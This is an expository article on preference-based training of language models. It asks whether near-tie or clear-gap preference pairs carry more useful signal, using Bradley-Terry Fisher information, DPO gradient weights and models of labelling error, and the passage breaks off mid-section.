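# Do small-margin preference pairs or clear-gap pairs give the more useful training signal?

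## What the margin of a preference pair is, and what counts as a useful signal

Preference learning is a late stage of language model training, after pre-training on a large body of text and fine-tuning on example answers. Developers use comparisons between answers to steer the model towards the ones people want. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as chosen (better) and the other as rejected (worse). The label may come from a paid human rater or from another language model acting as judge. Comparisons are practical because, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a rater who cannot say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still pick the more accurate of two answers with confidence.

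Two public datasets appear often in this literature. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, contains human comparisons of an assistant's responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. UltraFeedback contains about 61,000 prompts with responses that a language model rated numerically. In such datasets, the gap between the two responses in a pair varies widely, and small gaps are common. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half the pairs in UltraFeedback differ by less than one rating point. A rule for handling near-ties therefore affects a large part of the data.

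### From comparisons to a training loss

Nobody can observe the quality of a response directly. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality $r^*(x,y)$, and that only the difference in quality decides the odds:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

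Under this model, the better response usually wins, and it wins more reliably the further it is ahead. A difference of 0 makes the label a coin toss, a difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The label is a random draw even when the judge makes no mistake, so the 5% of reversals at a difference of 3 are due to chance rather than labelling errors. This makes low agreement between raters hard to interpret. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, but that number alone does not show how much of the disagreement is chance on close pairs and how much is error.

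A reward model is a network that learns from such pairs to give any response a score $r_\phi(x,y)$. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The procedure is a logistic regression on score differences, and its loss falls as the chosen responses score further above the rejected ones. Developers then use the reward model to train the language model by reinforcement learning. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

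Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. RLHF seeks the language model $\pi$ with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference training. This problem has an exact solution: multiply the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so the extra term cancels. Write $s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the log-ratio of a response, which is how far training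 has raised its log-probability above the reference model's. The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Training on it widens the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, measured from where the reference model had them.

### Three quantities called "margin"

Each of the three formulas applies the logistic function to a difference. Researchers have called all three differences a margin or a gap, though the three values can be completely different for the same pair.

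The *true gap* is $r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)$, the difference in quality by the standard that training is meant to capture. It is known only in simulations.

The *score margin* is the difference between two answers' scores from a reward model or a judge that assigns ratings, with the scores standing in for the answers' hidden quality. Its units depend on the scorer. Two points on a ten-point rating scale are not the same as a Bradley-Terry difference of 2, so a threshold from one study means little in another. Practitioners still use such thresholds. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled four answers per prompt, had a judge model rate each from 1 to 10, and paired the best with the worst. For helpfulness data, they kept the pair only if the ratings differed by at least 2 points and the best exceeded 6.

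The *implicit margin* is the quantity inside the DPO loss. It measures how much more a preference-trained model favors the chosen response over the rejected one than its reference model does. Before DPO training starts, the model and its reference are identical, so every implicit margin is zero. Sorting pairs by implicit margin therefore requires a model that has already had some preference training, though it need not be the model that is then trained on the selected pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) used an existing aligned model and its pre-alignment checkpoint to select pairs, then trained a different model on them. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a small model on a random sample of the data and used it to compute the margins.

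Some teams leave the factor $\beta$ out of the recipe, which changes every value but not the ranking. Others divide each log-ratio by the length of its response, which does change the ranking. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* that length normalization considerably shifted the order of pairs across a whole dataset.

An invented pair shows how much the three can differ. The prompt is "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mont Blanc?" The chosen response is "About 85 °C, because the air pressure is lower up there." The rejected response is "Water boils at 100 °C."

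- Suppose the true gap is 3, so that a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model would prefer the correct answer 95 times in 100. This is a clear-gap pair.
- A reward model that is insensitive to altitude gives the two fluent, on-topic sentences 4.1 and 3.9. The score margin is 0.2, which corresponds to a 55% chance, and the same pair is now a small-margin pair.
- A language model that has had DPO training on other data assigns the correct answer a log-probability of −30, up from −36 in its reference model, and the wrong answer −26, down from −12. The correct answer has gained 6 and the wrong one has lost 14. With $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit margin is $0.1 \times (6 + 14) = 2$: a clear-gap pair again.

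In the last case, at −26 against −30, the model is still more likely to write the wrong answer despite its sizable implicit margin, because the margin measures only the change from the reference model and not how likely the two responses were to begin with.

The score margin and the implicit margin also play different roles in training. If DPO reached the exact optimum for some reward function, the implicit margin of every pair would equal that function's margin. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, use this identity to treat the score margin as an estimate of the target for the implicit margin, which measures where the model is now. Selecting for large score margins is therefore compatible with selecting for small implicit margins, since both favor pairs whose implicit margin is far below its target. On real data, the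 two margins are only weakly correlated.

### Near zero is not the same as negative

Margins of 0.1 and −4 can both be called "small" because both are low values. But a margin of 0.1 means the scorer rates the two responses almost equally, while a margin of −4 means it rates the rejected response well above the chosen one, contrary to the label.

Wang and colleagues measured margins on HH-RLHF by training ten reward models on the same data in different random orders and averaging the ten margins for each pair. The average was negative for roughly a quarter of the training pairs. One pair with a margin near zero (0.0027) contains two clarifying questions of similar quality about a running routine. In a pair with a margin of 9.16, one response refuses to disclose a singer's home address and the other supplies one. When GPT-4 relabeled the validation pairs, it agreed with the original label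 on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of those near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Agreement on the near-zero pairs was close to chance, while agreement on the lowest pairs was far below it, which suggests that most of those labels are reversed. GPT-4 and the reward models may share some biases, so the exact figures deserve caution, but shared bias is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

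Whether this difference shows up in a study depends on whether the study uses signed or absolute margins. Suppose a second language model has moved the Mont Blanc answers in the wrong direction, giving an implicit margin of −1.5. The absolute margin is 1.5, a fairly clear gap, but the signed margin is lower than that of every tie in the dataset. A rule that keeps "the smallest margins" would therefore take this pair first if it used signed margins and pass it over if it used absolute ones. Qi and colleagues rank by signed value. They call negative gaps undesirable, a sign of inverted preference, and their theoretical case for small gaps assumes that the gaps are not negative. Yet their rule starts from the lowest number, so it selects the most negative pairs before any tie. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) measures difficulty by validation loss. With the DPO loss, this amounts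 to ranking by signed implicit margin in reverse. A tie has a loss of 0.69, and only a pair that the model orders wrongly can have a higher loss, so the pairs ranked most difficult are contradictions more than close calls.

Using absolute values also has a drawback, because it discards which answer each model prefers. Huang and colleagues describe a pair in which the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 above the correct one, while the language model's implicit margin was −5.5, in favour of the correct answer. Subtracting the signed margins gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, which would make the pair a high priority for training. Subtracting the absolute values gives 0.7, below the average of about 1.3, which excludes the pair. Excluding it was the better result here because the reward model was wrong. If the language model had been wrong instead, using absolute values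 would have discarded a useful correction.

A negative margin cannot occur in two common designs. In the first, used by Pang and colleagues, the same ratings choose the winner and measure the margin, so the winner never has the lower rating, and a pair that the rater got badly wrong looks like any other clear-gap pair. In the second, used by Yang and colleagues, researchers select pairs before anyone has labelled them, so there is no chosen response yet for the margin to contradict.

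A large implicit margin also doesn't guarantee that a pair is good data. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) includes, among its qualitative examples from HH-RLHF, a pair with a very large implicit margin whose label looks close to reversed. A few examples are weak evidence, but they fit the definition, because the implicit margin describes a model's state, and training on a bad label can also make the margin large.

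### Hard prompts and look-alike responses

Prompts can also be called difficult. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's difficulty as the mean reward of $N$ answers sampled from the model, where a lower mean indicates a harder prompt. They found that ten samples were enough for a stable ranking. Difficulty in this sense is independent of the margin. If five answers to a hard prompt score 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the mean is only 2, but the best and worst answers form a pair with a margin of 5. Five answers to an easy prompt may all score between 8.0 and 8.2, so no pair has a margin above 0.2. Ranking prompts by mean reward requires scores that are comparable between prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure this, because adding a constant to all scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Xiao and colleagues compared their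 ranking with GPT-4o's difficulty ratings, and the two placed more than 85% of prompts in the same quarter.

Textual similarity is yet another quantity. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) measures it as the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two responses, which are vectors that represent their content. By this measure, HH-RLHF has many more look-alike pairs than UltraFeedback. Two proofs that differ in one sign can be nearly identical as text but have a wide true gap, and two poems on the same subject can be equally good even if they share hardly a phrase.

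### Useful for what?

The other half of the question is just as loose, and researchers have used at least three standards for a "useful" pair.

One measure of usefulness is *information per label bought*. It applies when the responses already exist but each label must be paid for, so the task is to choose which pairs to send to a rater. Yang and colleagues sample eight responses per prompt, which makes 28 possible pairs, and ask which one to label. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, rank unlabelled pairs by Fisher information, a measure of how much a label is expected to narrow the estimate of the reward model's parameters. They compare an uninformative pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player.

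Another measure of usefulness is *benefit per pair kept*. The labels have already been paid for, some are wrong, and the developer wants the best subset to train on. Deng and colleagues look for the best tenth of UltraFeedback in this sense. Under this measure, a pair's value depends on what else is in the set. For example, *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), a theoretical study of simple classifiers rather than preference data, finds that it is better to keep the hard examples when data is abundant and the easy ones when it is scarce.

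The last is the *quality of the final model*, usually measured by how often another language model prefers its answers to a baseline's. Better data for a reward model does not always improve the final model. In experiments for *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), training with a reward model that ranked every answer correctly but gave them all nearly the same score produced a worse language model than training with less accurate reward models.

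A result that holds under one of these standards may not hold under another. A surprising label is very useful to someone buying labels from a reliable rater, but in a finished dataset the surprise may be the best sign that the label is wrong. Training on a selected tenth of a dataset can produce a better model than training on a random tenth, but a worse one than training on the whole dataset.

Some researchers favour clear-gap pairs because they think the label of a near-tie is mostly noise, while others favour small-margin pairs because they think a model has little left to learn from an obvious winner. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, call the published findings contradictory.

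## How informative a near-tie is when labels follow the preference model

Suppose every label is drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, with no labelling errors. The label for a near-tie is then hard to predict, so seeing it provides new information. But the two responses in a near-tie often hardly differ, and in that case the label provides little information about the model's parameters. Statisticians who plan paired comparisons use Fisher information, which accounts for both effects.

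### The information in one label

In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of numbers that describes a response and $\theta$ is the list of unknown weights. The feature difference of a pair is $d = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$, so the true gap is $\theta^\top d$, and the first response wins with probability $p = \sigma(\theta^\top d)$.

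Let $h$ be 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of the label is $h \log p + (1-h)\log(1-p)$, and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $(h-p)\,d$, the surprise in the result multiplied by the feature difference. A favourite that wins causes a small surprise, $1-p$, and causes it often. A favourite that loses causes a large one, $p$, but rarely. The average squared surprise is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$, which gives the Fisher information of one comparison:

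$$I = p(1-p)\; d\,d^\top$$

Information from independent labels adds up. With many labels, the inverse of the total approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, so twice the information means half the variance. The first factor depends only on the true gap:

| True gap | Better response wins | $p(1-p)$ | Labels needed to match one exact tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
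| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 14 |

If feature differences are equal in size, as the last column assumes, near-ties are the best pairs to label. Information falls slowly at first as the gap widens, and a pair with a gap of 1 still gives 79% as much information as an exact tie.

The assumption holds exactly in a classical problem where each item has its own free quality parameter and items share no features, so every feature difference consists of a 1 and a −1. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) studies how to compare such items with the fewest distinct pairings, which is three for four items. It uses D-optimality, which maximizes the determinant of the information matrix and so minimizes the volume of the region of plausible parameters. The paper proves that every D-optimal design of this minimal kind is a path, in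 which the first item is compared with the second, the second with the third, and so on. The determinant for a path is proportional to the product of $p(1-p)$ over its links, so the best path joins neighbours in the quality ranking. With four items of quality 0, 1, 2 and 3, pairing neighbours gives a determinant eight times that of pairing the best item with each of the others. Since the determinant grows with the cube of the number of labels, the second plan needs about twice as many labels to reach the same determinant.

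### Two ways for a gap to be small

Language model responses share features, and their feature differences vary greatly in size. The gap $\theta^\top d$ can be zero either because the feature difference $d$ is zero or because $d$ is large but its components, weighted by $\theta$, cancel.

Take two features, accuracy and brevity, each with a true weight of 1. In one pair, the first response is 2 points more accurate and 2 points less concise, so $d = (2,-2)$. In another, the responses differ by a swapped synonym, and $d = (0.1,-0.1)$. The gap is zero in both pairs, so each label is equally likely to favor either response. But the first pair carries 400 times as much information, because information grows with the square of the feature difference. Even a pair with a sizable gap can be more informative than the synonym pair. If the first response is 2 points more accurate and equally concise,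 the gap is 2, and the label contributes $0.105 \times 4 = 0.42$ to the information about the accuracy weight, compared with 0.0025 from the synonym pair.

Ranking pairs by gap doesn't distinguish between the two zero-gap pairs. Survey designers can avoid the useless kind because they build their own options. In *Utility Balance and Design Optimality in Logistic Models*, Schwabe, Graßhoff and colleagues construct optimal designs for paired comparisons in which one quantity can take any value. These designs come close to "utility balance", where the two options are about equally attractive, because adjusting the free quantity can shrink the gap while keeping the feature difference large. For example, a market researcher can take two very different products and adjust the price of one until buyers are torn. A developer who samples several responses to a prompt can't adjust the gap this way,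 so the near-ties are a mixture of real trade-offs and paraphrases.

At the start, if all the weights are zero, every $p$ is one half, so the gap doesn't affect how informative a pair is. *Optimal $2^K$ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) points out that under this assumption of indifference, the Bradley-Terry information reduces to that of an ordinary linear model, which depends only on feature differences. Someone who knows nothing yet about the weights should therefore compare responses whose features differ as much as possible.

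That advice stops applying as the weights become known. *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model* shows that the best design changes substantially with the true weights, so a developer would need to know the weights already to choose the best comparisons. The paper's solution is a set of comparisons that performs well for all possible weights. The alternative, common in work on reward models, is to label a batch, estimate the weights, and use the estimate to choose the next batch.

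### Why a gap of 2.4 can beat a tie

Now suppose that there is only one feature, and that everyone knows more of it is better. The open question is how strongly it sways the choice. Let the two responses differ by $x$ in this feature, and let the weight be 1, so that $x$ is also the gap. The information about the weight is $x^2 p(1-p)$:

| Gap $x$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
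| $x^2p(1-p)$ | 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

An exact tie gives no information about the feature's weight, because two responses with the same amount of the feature split the votes evenly whatever the weight is. A very wide gap gives almost none, because the same response wins almost every time. Setting the derivative to zero gives $2/x = \tanh(x/2)$, whose solution is $x \approx 2.40$, where the better response wins about 92% of the time. A weight other than 1 changes the best $x$ but leaves the best gap at 2.40. *A note on locally optimal designs for generalized linear models* (Idais, 2019) gives the same condition, written $2 + u + 2e^u - ue^u = 0$, for the optimal points of a logistic model with two factors and no constant term. The Bradley-Terry model also has no constant term, because anything common to both responses cancels.

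Idais also shows that when the constant is present, the optimal design places a third of its observations at the point where both factors are zero. For preference data, a constant would represent a judge's habit of favouring whichever response comes first. Comparing a response with itself would measure only that habit.

The one-feature result holds for any number of features if the aim is to learn the overall scale of the reward. Multiplying all the weights by 1.01 raises a gap of 3 to 3.03 but leaves a gap of 0 unchanged. The information about the scale is the squared gap times $p(1-p)$, which again peaks at a gap of 2.4 and is zero for ties. Near-ties teach a model how to trade one quality off against another, such as accuracy against brevity in the earlier example. Pairs with a moderate gap also teach it how strongly a given difference affects which response is preferred.

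Psychophysics, the measurement of perception, has the same division. Researchers present a faint sound or light and estimate both the level that people detect half the time and how steeply detection improves around that level. For logistic models with two parameters, *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009) reports that optimal designs use two points placed symmetrically around the 50% point. Under D-optimality, they fall where the chance of a positive answer is about 18% and 82%. Simulations in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* are consistent with this. Several adaptive procedures estimated the threshold about equally well, but the one that also tested levels with high and low rates of correct answers estimated the slope best. That procedure may have had an unfair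 advantage, according to the paper, because it often assumed the same curve that generated the simulated answers.

A reward model used to pick the best of several sampled responses only has to rank them correctly. In reinforcement learning, the scale of its rewards also matters, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the drift penalty $\beta$, and the model being trained moves further from its reference than it should.

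A gap of 2.4 is a poor threshold for filtering data because the peak is broad. The information stays above half its maximum for gaps from about 1.1 to 4.5, where the better response wins between 75% and 99% of the time.

### A labeller who never errs

The intuition that close calls are the most informative comes partly from a different setting, in which the labeller always picks the better response, even if it is only slightly better. Suppose one point of accuracy is worth $t$ points of brevity, with $t$ somewhere between 0 and 1. If the labeller compares a response that is 1 point more accurate with one that is $c$ points more concise, they pick the more accurate one exactly when $t > c$.

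The best plan is a binary search starting at $c = 0.5$. Each answer halves the interval in which $t$ can lie, so ten answers shrink it to less than a thousandth of its original length. A comparison far from the boundary adds no information because its outcome is already certain. With many features, each answer rules out the weight vectors on one side of the plane $\theta^\top d = 0$, and the best pair is one whose plane cuts the remaining candidates in half.

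Comparisons at the boundary are still the most informative when labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, but many more of them are needed. Let the gap be $10(t-c)$. A comparison placed exactly at the tie has information $10^2 \times 0.25 = 25$ about $t$, so the standard error after $n$ labels is $0.2/\sqrt{n}$. Reaching a standard error of one thousandth takes 40,000 labels, even with every comparison placed at the tie. The error-free labeller needed only ten because each answer was reliable, even on close calls. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the label on a close call is nearly a coin toss, so it takes the average of many labels to show which side is preferred.

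An error-free labeller's choices contain no information about the scale of the rewards, because doubling all the rewards changes none of the choices. When a model can fit these labels perfectly, the logistic loss has no finite optimum, because increasing the margins always lowers it further. Automatic checks come close to this kind of labeller on some tasks. For example, a program either passes its unit tests or fails them. Human preferences between two acceptable essays are much closer to the coin toss.

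### A true tie and an unsettled question

A binary search asks about a pair whose order is not yet known, and such a pair need not be a tie. A reward model can give a pair a margin of zero because its training data provide good evidence that the responses are equal, or because the data don't show which one is better.

Mutual information distinguishes a known tie from a pair whose better response is uncertain. It is the current uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known. Suppose two hypotheses about the reward are equally credible. If the reward gap is 0 under both, the label is a coin flip with one bit of uncertainty. Knowing which hypothesis is right would remove none of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero. If the gap is +3 under one hypothesis and −3 under the other, the average forecast is still 50%, and the label again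 has one bit of uncertainty. But knowing which hypothesis is right would make the label 95% predictable, leaving only 0.28 bits of uncertainty. The label therefore gives 0.72 bits of information about the reward.

| Gap under the two hypotheses | Average forecast | Uncertainty of the label | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| +1 and −1 | 50% | 1 bit | 0.16 bits |
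| +3 and −3 | 50% | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |
| +2 and +4 | 93% | 0.36 bits | 0.03 bits |

The forecast is identical in three of the four rows, so no rule based on the forecast alone can distinguish those rows. In the +3 and −3 row, the pair has a wide true gap under either hypothesis, and the model's average margin is zero only because the two values cancel. Labels are most informative on pairs where the labeller probably has a clear preference but the model's hypotheses give different predictions.

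Qi and colleagues support their preference for small implicit margins by noting that the entropy of the predicted preference, shown in the second-to-last column, is highest at a margin of zero. They infer that such pairs have the most information content for learning. The inference holds only if the uncertainty lies in the model and not in the pair. Entropy includes both kinds of uncertainty, and a true tie has the maximum possible entropy. The argument also applies to labels that are still unknown, but the pairs in a finished dataset are already labeled.

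Fisher information and mutual information meet in a formula that is easy to compute. Suppose the current beliefs about the weights are roughly normal with covariance $\Sigma$. One more label then reduces the uncertainty about the weights by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\big(1 + p(1-p)\; d^\top \Sigma\, d\big) \text{ bits}$$

The term $d^\top \Sigma\, d$ is the variance of the pair's predicted gap. A predicted near-tie maximizes $p(1-p)$, but its label is informative only if the predicted gap is also uncertain. Labels on paraphrases add little information because $d$ is small, and labels on well-understood trade-offs add little because earlier labels have already shrunk $\Sigma$ in those directions.

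### What happened when researchers selected pairs this way

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review, describes the determinant of the Fisher information as a principled replacement for rules of thumb in choosing which pairs to label. Shen and colleagues compared this criterion with those rules. They computed it from the last-layer features of a reward model, using the model's current predictions for $p$. A second version, which they call past-aware, added the information from earlier labels. Three of the rival rules each isolate one ingredient of the theory. Entropy sampling picks the pairs that the current model predicts to be closest, maximum-difference sampling picks those with the widest predicted margin, and a third rule uses only the spread of the feature differences.

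The experiments used prompts from HH-RLHF, responses from three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and an existing reward model in place of human raters. In each round, the researchers drew 500 prompts, chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs to label, and retrained. They then measured how well the new reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was. The two Fisher criteria, which weigh a pair's closeness together with its feature difference, gave better results across the models and datasets than labeling the closest pairs or the widest pairs. Their results also varied much less between runs than those of the alternatives.

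Another result from the same study suggests a reason. Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons across prompts, in which the rater judges a response to one prompt against a response to another. Every method became more efficient, and entropy sampling gained the most. This would fit if entropy sampling does poorly within a prompt because the closest pairs are often similar responses, since responses to different prompts can have equal scores without resembling each other. Shen and colleagues do not test that explanation directly. They also measure closeness by the margin predicted by a model still in training, which can be far from the true gap in early rounds.

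Reducing error in the estimated reward helps more in some directions than in others. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, weight each direction of error in $\theta$ by how much it would change the language model trained on the reward. The weight is high for features that vary among the model's likely responses to the same prompt, and zero for features those responses all share. A label that only improves the estimate for a shared feature therefore has Fisher information but no practical use.

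Du and colleagues also correct for the judge's bias when picking pairs. Suppose the judge favors longer responses, and in every selected pair the better response is also longer by a matching amount. The judge's labels then reflect only the sum of the two effects, so pairs that seem highly informative about quality tell us nothing about it until human labels separate quality from length. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models, they compared their rule with the same rule without the correction. Across 17 judges, the correction cut the average loss of the resulting model by 29.1%. It depends on a good description of the bias, which has to come from earlier data, and the paper shows that errors in that description can make the corrected rule perform worse than the uncorrected one.

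### How hard DPO pushes on each pair

DPO works on labels that already exist, and what matters there is how strongly each pair pulls on the language model. Let $m$ be the implicit margin of a pair. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative is $-(1-\sigma(m)) = -\sigma(-m)$. The chain rule gives the gradient, in which the reference model no longer appears because it is fixed:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\;\sigma(-m)\;\nabla_\theta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big]$$

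The bracket plays the part of the feature difference, and $\sigma(-m)$ is the weight that the pair receives.

| Implicit margin $m$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO weight $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| $p(1-p)$ at the same value | 0.018 | 0.105 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.018 |

The weight falls steadily as the margin rises, and it approaches 1 for pairs that the model orders strongly against the label. Qi and colleagues derive the same expression and both limits, but they give its maximum as one half, at a margin of zero, which holds only under their assumption that no margin is negative. In the Mont Blanc example, the model with an implicit margin of 2 would give the pair a weight of 0.12, and the model that had moved the wrong way, to −1.5, would give it 0.82. A large weight is useful if the label is right but harmful if an error has flipped it.

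The two rows of the table differ because $p(1-p)$ averages over a result that is still unknown, and so treats +2 and −2 alike, while the DPO weight applies to a known result. If labels follow the model's own forecast, the average of the squared weight is exactly $p(1-p)$, and the average of the pushes themselves, with their directions, is zero. For example, if a hundred raters label a true tie to which the model also gives even odds, each label pushes with a weight of one half, about fifty in each direction, and the pair ends up roughly where it started. With only one rater, the model gets a single push of the same strength in a direction decided by chance, so a large gradient is a sign that the model will move but doesn't show that it will improve.

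At the start of DPO training, every implicit margin is zero, so every pair has a weight of one half, whatever its true gap or score margin. The pairs differ in the bracketed term of the gradient. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, analyse this phase with a linear approximation of DPO, in which a pair with feature difference $\delta$ pushes the model along $\delta$, and one step of size $\eta$ on a single pair raises its margin to $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta\beta^2\|\delta\|^2$. If one pair's feature difference is ten times as long as another's, its margin grows a hundred times as fast. A small implicit margin early in training may therefore mean only that the model represents the two responses similarly, and they need not be close in quality.

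Cai and colleagues illustrate this with the programming task of finding the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number differs from the correct one in the key operation. A program that returns the largest number or zero, whichever is greater, shares that operation and differs only in a detail. Both programs fail the unit tests, but the second gives DPO less contrast with the correct program.

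Their experiments are partly consistent with this account. They trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on pairs in which the chosen program was correct and the rejected one failed at least one test. The rejected programs came either from the model being trained or from a smaller one. On the coding task, all 18 combinations with a smaller source gave better results than the model's own failures. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 59.7% when none of the rejected programs came from a 1-billion-parameter model and 63.3% when all of them did. Within each source, rejected programs to which the reference model assigned low probability worked better than those to which it assigned high probability, by about one percentage point for one of the small sources. But contrast with the specific mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because rejected programs still helped more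 than gibberish of the same length after the researchers had assigned them to the wrong prompts and shuffled their tokens.

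## How labelling errors change the value of near-ties

Raters misread questions, click the wrong button or reward an answer for its length. Mistakes like these reverse some labels on top of the chance variation that the Bradley-Terry model already includes. Let $e$ be the flip rate, the probability that an error reverses a label. The recorded label favours the first response if that response won and the label survived, or if it lost and the label flipped. The total probability is

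$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mixture and gives each pair its own flip rate. Whether near-ties remain the best pairs to label depends on how that rate varies with the gap.

### The information in a label that may be wrong

When the gap widens slightly, $p$ rises at the rate $p(1-p)$, and $q$ rises at only $(1-2e)$ times that rate. Fisher information is the squared rate of change divided by the variance of the recorded label, which is now $q(1-q)$:

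$$I = \frac{(1-2e)^2\,[p(1-p)]^2}{q(1-q)}\; d\,d^\top$$

When $e = 0$, this is the earlier formula, $p(1-p)\,dd^\top$. The table gives the factor in front of $dd^\top$ for error-free labels, for errors that flip 20% of labels at every gap, and for errors that flip labels at a rate of $0.4\exp(-\text{gap})$. This last rate is 40% at a tie, 15% at a gap of 1, 5% at a gap of 2 and under 1% at a gap of 4.

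| True gap | No errors | 20% flipped at every gap | Flips concentrated near ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.060 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

When labelling errors are equally likely on every pair, near-ties remain the most informative pairs, and their advantage grows. With 20% of labels flipped, a tie keeps 36% of its information, while a pair with a gap of 4 keeps about 4%. With clean labels, a response that is 4 ahead loses 1.8% of the time, and how often it loses indicates the size of the gap. The flipped labels raise the recorded losses to 21%, and nearly all of them are errors, so they give little information about the gap. Errors also favor smaller gaps when the aim is to learn the overall scale of the reward, where the most informative gap falls from 2.4 to about 1.7.

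Errors concentrated near ties reverse the ranking, so a pair with a gap of 1 now carries more than eight times the information of a tie. Much milder concentration can also reverse it. If the labels at a gap of 1 contain no errors, ties become less informative than those pairs once more than 5.7% of tie labels are flipped. Against error-free pairs with a gap of 2, the threshold is about 18%.

The formula treats the flip rate as a known constant for each pair. A learner that also accounts for how the rate falls as the gap widens can learn more, because a wider gap makes both a win for the better response more likely and a labelling error less likely. The information rises to 0.191 at a gap of 1 and 0.135 at a gap of 2, but stays at 0.010 at a tie.

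Errors can be somewhat concentrated near ties, however, without making ties less informative than wider gaps. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates confused annotators by dividing the difference they judge by a temperature $\tau$ before applying the logistic function, and calls this more realistic than uniform flipping. (Its annotators judge which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference, but the arithmetic is the same.) Applied to ordinary pairs, $\tau = 2$ gives a flip rate of 25% near a tie, 20% at a gap of 2 and 10% at a gap of 4. The information, $q(1-q)/\tau^2$, still peaks at a gap of zero. Moderate gaps become more informative than ties only if the error rate falls more steeply than this as the gap widens.

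### How flat the choice curve is at a tie

The information from labelling an exact tie is four times the squared slope of the recorded win rate at a gap of zero. If raters cannot perceive small differences, the curve is flat there, so the label gives no information, no matter how unpredictable it is.

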